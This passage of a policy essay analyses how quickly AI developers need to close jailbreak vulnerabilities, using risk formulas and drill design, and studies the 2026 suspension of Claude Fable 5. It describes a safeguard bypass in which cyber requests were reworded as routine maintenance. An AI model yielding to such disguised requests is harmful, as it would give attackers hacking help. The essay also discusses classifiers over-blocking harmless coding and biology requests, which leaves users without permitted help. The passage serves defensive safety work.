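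These estimates go out of date as people find and share new jailbreaks, so the red team keeps working for months after release, searching the internet and buying jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker might. Suppose somebody in the example publishes a jailbreak that cuts the extra time from 40 days to 5. The work then takes 25 days, and if four people in ten would persist that long, the assistant adds 0.07 successful attacks a year, seven times as many as before.

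The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead, and if the forecast exceeds the threshold, it has to improve the safeguards or restrict access before the month is over. Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary, but they check it by simulating a deployment in which novices begin attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak then makes the safeguards useless overnight. The risk rises gradually after the jailbreak because people still need time to finish their attempts. With the example settings, it takes three months to pass the threshold, so a response within one month is fast enough.

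The simulation is the most useful part of the paper for judging a response plan, because it derives the deadline from how attackers work. It tracks the annualized rate of harm at each moment. Keeping this rate below the developer's limit every day also keeps the year's total below the limit, so this test is stricter than the criterion above, which can allow a short spike.

The three months depend heavily on the assumption that attackers work slowly. Clymer and colleagues say that even a month would be too long if a universal jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast harms as an open problem. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt to cause harm. This may be wrong if the jailbreak spreads on social media, where it could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. Their model doesn't cover skilled attackers,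 so the developer needs a separate argument that the assistant adds little to what those attackers can already do.

Finally, the developer assembles the evidence into a safety case. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above the threshold, and smaller claims support it. For example, one is that the red team is at least as capable as real novices, and another is that the set of requests represents what novices would ask. A third is that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month. The developer supports this claim with its written policy, which is weak evidence because a policy records what the company intends, not how fast its staff can act.

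### How risk grows while a vulnerability is open

A simpler calculation shows why the length of the exposure window matters so much. All the numbers in it are made up for illustration.

Suppose that *a* attackers a day acquire a jailbreak, and that each of them then has a chance *h* per day of causing the harm. After *t* days, *at* attackers have it, so the chance of harm on that day is about *aht*. Adding up the days in a window of *T* days gives

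added risk ≈ *ahT*²/2

Let *a* = 2 and *h* = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. A window of 2 days then adds a risk of 0.00004, and a window of 20 days adds 0.004. The second window is ten times as long but adds a hundred times the risk, because more attackers get the jailbreak and the early ones have it for longer.

Suppose the developer's limit is 0.001 a year, or one such event in a thousand years. Ignoring ordinary risk, a developer that closes every vulnerability in 2 days can have 25 a year without exceeding the limit. A developer that takes 20 days can't have even one, because the risk from a single window is four times the yearly limit. If the ordinary risk is 0.0004, the faster developer has 0.0006 left, which is enough for 15 vulnerabilities.

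The formula also gives the longest acceptable window. With the same numbers and no ordinary risk, that window is 10 days for one vulnerability a year, 5 days for four and 2 days for 25.

A partial interim measure can make a slow repair acceptable. Suppose the full fix takes 20 days, but on day 2 the developer tightens a classifier to block 90% of the harmful use. The first two days add 0.00004, and the remaining 18 add a tenth of what they otherwise would, or about 0.0004. The total is about 0.00044 instead of 0.004, so the developer could tolerate two such vulnerabilities a year.

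The results change a great deal with how the jailbreak spreads and what attackers do with it:

| Situation | Risk added in 2 days | Risk added in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two attackers a day acquire the jailbreak | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
| Somebody publishes it, and 100 attackers have it on the first day | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Two a day acquire it, and each stays dangerous for 100 days after the fix | 0.004 | 0.044 |
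| Two a day acquire it, but each needs 14 days of access before they can do harm | 0 | 0.0004 |

If somebody publishes the jailbreak on the first day, the number of attackers starts high instead of growing from zero. If no more join, the risk grows in proportion to *T*. With 100 attackers, it rises by 0.001 a day, which uses up the developer's whole yearly limit on the first day. Responding ten times faster now cuts the risk by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. A plan therefore needs a separate, much shorter deadline for jailbreaks that are already public.

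In the third situation, the model's answers stay useful after the developer has blocked the jailbreak. For example, someone who saved instructions for making a toxin still has them. In the table, each attacker gets everything they need on the day they acquire the jailbreak and remains dangerous for another 100 days. Almost all of the risk from a 2-day window therefore comes after the fix. To stay within the limit for a single vulnerability, the developer would have to fix it in about 12 hours.

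The last row represents the slow attackers that Clymer and colleagues have in mind. If nobody can do harm without two weeks of continuous help, a 2-day window adds nothing, and a 20-day window adds less than half of the yearly limit. The same response time can therefore be short enough for one kind of misuse and far too long for another. A plan with a single deadline is probably too slow for the worst cases or needlessly demanding for the mild ones. Severity ratings are a practical way to set different deadlines, as long as they reflect how quickly an attacker could act.

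*T* also includes the time before the developer discovers a jailbreak, so a plan that states only how fast staff will act on a report can leave out most of the risk. Suppose a developer takes ten days to learn about each jailbreak and one more day to contain it. With the numbers above, this 11-day window adds 0.0012, which is over the limit. Halving the containment time to 12 hours reduces this to 0.0011, which is still over the limit. Halving the detection time to five days instead reduces it to 0.0004.

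### Evidence that staff can meet the deadline

A developer can commit to a two-day response in its plan without being able to achieve it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers run drills to practise their response before deployment. They mention this only in a footnote, but drills deserve more emphasis because much of the paper's argument depends on the response time.

A useful drill would test the whole response, including detection. A red-teamer could use a working jailbreak from an ordinary-looking account without warning the response team. The drill would measure the time from that first use until the jailbreak and its close variants no longer worked anywhere the model is available. To avoid producing dangerous material, the developer could temporarily treat a harmless subject as forbidden and have the red-teamer seek answers about that. Some drills should begin at night, and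 some while staff are already dealing with another incident. A meeting where managers talk through a scenario is easier to run and can expose gaps in authority, but it doesn't measure how long the response takes.

A few drills can reveal that a plan doesn't work, but showing that it is reliable takes many more. If ten drills in a row meet a two-day deadline, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It would take 59 successes in a row to bring that figure below 5%. The developer can add evidence from real incidents, which have the advantage of not being staged.

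A useful record of each past incident gives the dates when somebody first used the jailbreak, when the developer learned of it, when the developer contained the risk and when a fix passed its tests. The developer should report every window, not just a typical one, because the risk depends on the square of the time. Suppose the developer closed nine vulnerabilities in 2 days each and one in 20. Using the median of 2 days for all ten gives a total added risk of 0.0004. The true total is 0.0044, which is more than four times the yearly limit, and over 90% of that total comes from the one slow case.

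Past response times will also look too good if the developer never discovered some of the jailbreaks, since those stay usable the longest and don't appear in the record. Planted jailbreaks help because the red team knows about all of them, including those that monitoring misses.

Staffing matters most when several reports arrive together. Suppose five vulnerabilities open on the same day and one team fixes them in turn, taking 2 days over each. The windows last 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days and together add 0.0022, compared with 0.0002 if five teams had worked at the same time. Few developers could keep five teams on standby, but one team could spend the first day putting an interim restriction on all five vulnerabilities and then work through the repairs. A plan should state how many serious incidents the staff can handle at once and what the company will do if there are more. More could well arrive,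 because a new attack technique may produce many working jailbreaks in the same week.

The developer also needs to have tested withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is the only measure that is sure to end access through a hosted service, so the time it takes puts an upper limit on how long a known vulnerability can stay open. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November statement, OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. A response plan needs a specific, checkable number like this, but OpenAI's figure applies to jobs inside the company, and withdrawing a public model is harder.

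A developer can test a withdrawal without cutting off all its customers by switching off the model for a small share of traffic, or in one region at a quiet hour, and checking that requests go to the fallback. It can also use the scheduled retirement of an old model as a full rehearsal. The test has to include every cloud company that offers the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required the company to document how models on other companies' platforms would meet the same standard.

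Some of the evidence that a plan is sufficient has to come after approval. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to specify in advance what data would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. For a response plan, that data could be the number of serious jailbreaks and the length of each window. If the developer assumed four serious jailbreaks a year and has already had six by June, its estimate was too low, and it should redo the calculation without waiting for harm to occur.

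Someone outside the company should check these records, because the developer has an interest in the result. Under its current policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The policy no longer commits Anthropic to exercises or rapid remediation, so the reviewer may have no reason to look at either. Anthropic could fix this without changing the policy by including its exercise results and response times in the Risk Reports. If it said there that it responds within two days, it would have to keep doing so or report the deviation.

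### Deciding when the inputs are guesses

The obvious objection to this calculation is that nobody knows the inputs. A company may be able to use its logs to count the accounts that used a jailbreak, and so roughly estimate *a* after the event. But *h* is the chance that somebody with access causes a catastrophe, and there is no record of such catastrophes to estimate it from. Clymer and colleagues describe their own calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". A company that wants to keep selling its model could choose inputs that give the answer it likes, and the decimals in the result might lead readers to mistake a guess for a measurement.

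This objection is right that the results are imprecise. They can't show whether a particular plan adds a risk of 0.0004 or 0.0006. But a developer doesn't need that much precision to choose between plans, and some conclusions don't depend on the uncertain inputs. For example, if attackers acquire a jailbreak at a steady rate and can cause harm only while it works, halving the exposure window cuts the added risk by three quarters, whatever *a* and *h* are.

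Errors in the inputs also have a less than proportional effect on the deadline, because the longest acceptable window depends on the square root of *a* × *h*. If the developer's estimate of *h* is a hundred times too low, the acceptable window for one vulnerability a year shrinks from 10 days to 1. That is a serious mistake, but the developer would still know to plan in days and hours instead of months.

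Using ranges is more honest than using single values, and it can still settle the question. Suppose experts think that between one and four attackers a day would acquire a typical jailbreak, and that *h* lies somewhere between 0.000003 and 0.00003. The highest estimate of the risk is then 40 times the lowest. For a developer that expects four vulnerabilities a year, the results are:

| Exposure window | Lowest estimate of added risk per year | Highest estimate | Compared with a limit of 0.001 |
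|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.00002 | 0.00096 | Below it throughout |
| 5 days | 0.00015 | 0.006 | Could be either |
| 20 days | 0.0024 | 0.096 | Above it throughout |

Leaving aside ordinary risk, the 2-day plan passes and the 20-day plan fails, even though nobody knows the inputs well. Only the 5-day plan is in doubt, so the developer needs a rule for doubtful cases.

A sensible rule is that the developer must show that its plan is sufficient, and restrict or withdraw the model if it can't. During an incident, the developer would set a date for withdrawing the model unless the jailbreak has been contained by then. This removes much of the guesswork about *T*, because the developer can choose how long a known vulnerability stays open even if it can't know how many attackers there are. It remains uncertain how long the vulnerability was open before anyone noticed.

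Under this rule, developers will sometimes withdraw a model when the real risk was small. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. If experts pick the most pessimistic value for every input, the combined estimate may be far more pessimistic than any of them believes. It would be better for them to also estimate the total directly and explain any large difference between the two figures. The developer can also choose a milder restriction if it brings the highest estimate below the limit. For the 5-day plan, an interim measure that blocked 90% of harmful use from the first day would reduce the highest estimate from 0.006 to 0.0006.

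Independent experts should set the ranges and the limit, or at least review them. The limit is partly a moral and political choice, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers and have not agreed to the risk. A limit that looks strict for one company can also allow a much larger total risk when several companies adopt it. If ten developers each accept a risk of 0.001 a year, the public faces a risk of about 0.01 a year, or one such event per century on average.

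The objection is strongest for harms that need only a few answers from the model. If experts can't rule out that one leaked set of instructions would lead to a pandemic, the highest estimate may exceed the limit after an hour, and no response plan would be sufficient, however well practised. The developer would have to keep the capability away from the general public from the start.

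## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 as a test case

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had about a day to decide how to respond to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. They had no agreed way to estimate the risk, and they reached opposite conclusions. The government then imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone for more than 18 days.

### From release to return

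Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had few safeguards, and only trusted partners in the Glasswing programme could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so only its safeguards kept ordinary users from using the same hacking capabilities.

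That week, researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

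The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic argued on the calls that the jailbreak was minor, and officials who wanted a fix could easily have taken that as a refusal.

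At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, republished by News Times (2026), the company would need a licence "until further notice" to give any foreign national access to either model, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. Anthropic shut off both models for all users. Willison (2026) had a script calling Fable 5 repeatedly, which stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

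Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that this did not affect Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

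### What worried the government

The government has said little in public about its reasons. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he didn't explain why that risk called for an order that day. Sacks pointed to the jailbreak and argued that a bypass that lets somebody operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

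An older dispute concerned who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says nobody raised this during the conversations about the jailbreak.

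This older dispute would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 couldn't make Mythos 5 more dangerous, since users of Mythos 5 already had the capabilities that the jailbreak was supposed to unlock. Withdrawing Mythos 5 made sense only if the government was also worried about who was using it, so the order seems to have addressed a second problem besides the safeguard vulnerability.

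### Whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security. Anthropic asked her to review the report, and in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. The model refused to look for security problems when asked directly but did much of the same work when the request sounded like routine maintenance. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to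 exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

Much of the evidence about the jailbreak and the repair comes from Anthropic itself:

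| Claim | Who makes it | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| The technique got past Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic accepts it, though Moussouris wouldn't call it a bypass |
| Weaker models can do the same | Anthropic | About 100 security professionals agree, but most hadn't read the report |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | No separate figure from CAISI or Amazon |
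| The old and new safeguards are both extraordinarily strong | CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, according to Anthropic | CAISI tested both versions, but the verdict comes through Anthropic |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June | Anthropic | FAR.AI found none in its own tests in June and July |

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which lifted the controls, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the verdict. But "extraordinarily strong" is not a measurement, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the comparison with weaker models to CAISI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which may be why Anthropic had to report the result itself.

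The comparison with weaker models also proves less than Anthropic suggests. Amazon's researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, which other models could find too. Success on those does not show how the models would compare on harder tasks. An attacker would use the same technique on code with undiscovered flaws, where the underlying model's extra skill might matter.

Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-class models. It could have tested this by checking whether the technique got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic describes no such test in its 12 June statement or 30 June post. It may still be right, since the technique took a lot of manual work and a longer attack would have had to get past Fable 5's other safeguards. But on 12 June, neither side could have known whether the claim was true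 from Amazon's examples alone.

### Who heard first, and who rated it

Detection went well, in that a skilled outside team found the weakness within three days of the launch and told the developer. Kahn (2026) writes in Fortune that it remains unclear why Amazon decided to test the safeguards and exactly when it contacted Anthropic.

In ordinary software disclosure, an embargo would have given Anthropic time to respond. Here the government heard within days, through a conversation between executives and officials. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to warn governments about jailbreaks. This case shows that officials who receive such a warning need somewhere to send it, though it doesn't refute Barton-Cooper and Gleave's position. If Jassy's report had gone straight to CAISI, its staff could have tried the technique on Fable 5 and on weaker models before anyone drafted an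 order.

Anthropic also had a way to find out whether anybody else had used the technique. It required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly to research jailbreaks, and the model had been public for only three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, mentions the retained data but not a search of it, and the company's post of 30 June doesn't mention a search either. Anthropic needed to know that night if somebody else had used the technique, and if nobody had, telling officials so would probably have calmed them more than a comparison with GPT-5.5.

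Nobody had a scale for rating the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic called it narrow and minor, while the government treated it as a threat to national security. On the scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards, the jailbreak would have rated at the lowest level, based on the company's own finding that it provided no capability gain. The government apparently had no formal assessment of its own. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required.

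Asking an outside expert for a second opinion was sensible, but Anthropic chose the expert by itself. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that involving her may have made things worse. Her technical judgement doesn't depend on her politics, but an outside reviewer helps only if both sides accept the result. A response plan can name one in advance. CAISI was an obvious choice, but it tested the safeguards only after Anthropic had withdrawn the model.

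### Why everyone lost access

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The only safe way to comply was to cut off everyone. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom needed the models for their work.

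The shutdown was reasonably fast. Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the letter, and the company spent some of that time talking to officials, so the technical work may have been much quicker. His script tested only Anthropic's own service, so his log doesn't show when access ended on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which also offered Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers had a fallback.

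Fable 5 already sent risky cybersecurity requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Before the letter arrived, Anthropic could have temporarily widened that rule to cover the kind of request in Amazon's report. This would have been much milder than a shutdown, though it would have sent a lot of harmless coding work to the weaker model. Neither side's account mentions such an offer. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That is easy to claim afterwards, and the National Security Agency's earlier push for controls makes it doubtful. Still, a few days of extra false positives would have been worth accepting for a chance to avoid a shutdown.

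Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. Its users were organisations that Anthropic could list by name, and the government could approve the list. A developer that already knows its most important customers, such as hospitals and security teams, may in the same way be able to restore their access first.

### What the new classifier achieved

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks this specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

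This is a good result against the reported technique, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how the classifier handled reworded versions. If 1% of attempts still got through, independently of each other, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, monitoring should detect 99 blocked requests from one account, and a single success may be of little use if Anthropic is right about the lack of detail.

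Moussouris had written in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about whether it could be fixed, at least for this technique, but right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too strict, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

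Training the classifier probably took only a small part of the 18 days. Sangfor retrains its classifier for a new threat in about 16 hours. Anthropic's classifier is probably more complicated, and it had to be tested with the government, but even if the engineering took a week, negotiation and review would account for most of the suspension.

### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic made several promises about future jailbreaks:

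- A team would monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.
- Researchers could report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new programme on HackerOne.
- For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic would start putting preliminary mitigations in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity.
- It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and notify the government, and share the new safeguards so that officials could test them.

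It also promised government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and said it would join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order of 2 June had set up. In a letter quoted by techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

The promise of immediate mitigations is narrow. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Amazon's finding was far less severe. More importantly, the promise applies only once Anthropic has confirmed the severity, and the dispute in June was about what to do before anyone had confirmed it. The same dispute could therefore happen again without Anthropic breaking its promise.

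The HackerOne programme is running, so Anthropic has kept the promise that is easiest to check. The clearinghouse also exists, and Moussouris was writing about its launch by mid-July, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic joined it.

The other promises are harder to check. Notices to the government are normally private, and only a serious emergency would test the promise of immediate mitigations. In December, five months after Anthropic promised round-the-clock monitoring, Kuszmar said that the company hadn't answered his messages about the Inception jailbreak. This is a small piece of evidence about how well Anthropic handles reports, but it doesn't show that the company broke its promise, because he may not have used a channel that the new team monitors and Inception isn't specific to cyber misuse.

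Anthropic had also said that it would keep working to reduce false positives, and it has published results from that work. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), posted on 7 August, the company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests after these changes, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now ask about symptoms or lab results, but the classifier still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

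The post is good evidence that Anthropic revisits and refines blunt restrictions, but it contains little evidence about safety. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate and doesn't say whether jailbreaks became easier to find. An 85% drop in blocked requests would be worth much less if the requests that now get through included a few dangerous ones.

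Anthropic changed the cyber safeguards in September with the next version of the model, Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5 in June would therefore have been allowed under the September safeguards.

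Anthropic also relaxed its data retention rule. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data, until it introduces a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic has good commercial reasons for the change, since it said in June that the 30-day rule caused real problems with customers. But the change limits how much Anthropic can learn from its logs if somebody reports a jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

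### Whether the order was out of proportion

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, which argued that Fable 5 was good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that taking it away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were advancing. After the model's return, Moussouris argued in another Luta Security post that attackers had carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. She had predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. Her prediction proved partly right in September, when GLM-5.3 came close to the earlier Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests.

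Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed export control powers for publicly available AI systems that people use over an API. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick on 18 June, described the order as a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole AI industry.

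Anthropic warned that a government policy of recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases. That is true of a rule covering all models, since testers have found some way around every model's safeguards. But an official told Axios that the administration was applying the rule only to models at Mythos's level or above. The argument for caution is much stronger for those models. On the Friday, officials had a warning from a credible company about a model that its own developer described as too dangerous to release without safeguards. If the technique had turned out to be universal, anybody with access to Fable 5 could have used nearly all the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic reassured them, but it had an obvious interest in keeping the model online.

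Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, blames both sides. He thinks governments should base such decisions on formal assessments, not on phone calls from Amazon's chief executive. He also thinks Anthropic should simply have agreed when officials asked it to re-examine its safeguards. This seems right, because Anthropic could have accepted a temporary restriction without admitting that the jailbreak was serious.

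Caution can justify a short restriction, but the justification weakens as people learn more. Anthropic, Amazon and the government all had access to the technique and could have tested it over the weekend, on Fable 5 and on weaker models. After that, the severity was less uncertain, and keeping the model offline longer required a better reason than the original warning. The public record contains no such reason specific to the jailbreak. Concerns about Chinese access to Mythos may have justified tighter control of that model, but they were a poor reason to keep Fable 5 from ordinary users.

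The order's worst flaw as a containment measure was that it had no end date and no test Anthropic could pass to have it lifted. Lutnick could have asked for the milder routing rule first, or limited the shutdown to three days unless CAISI found the technique unlocked abilities that weaker models lacked. With the three-day limit, Anthropic would have known what it had to show, and the government would still have kept the model offline while the danger was most uncertain.
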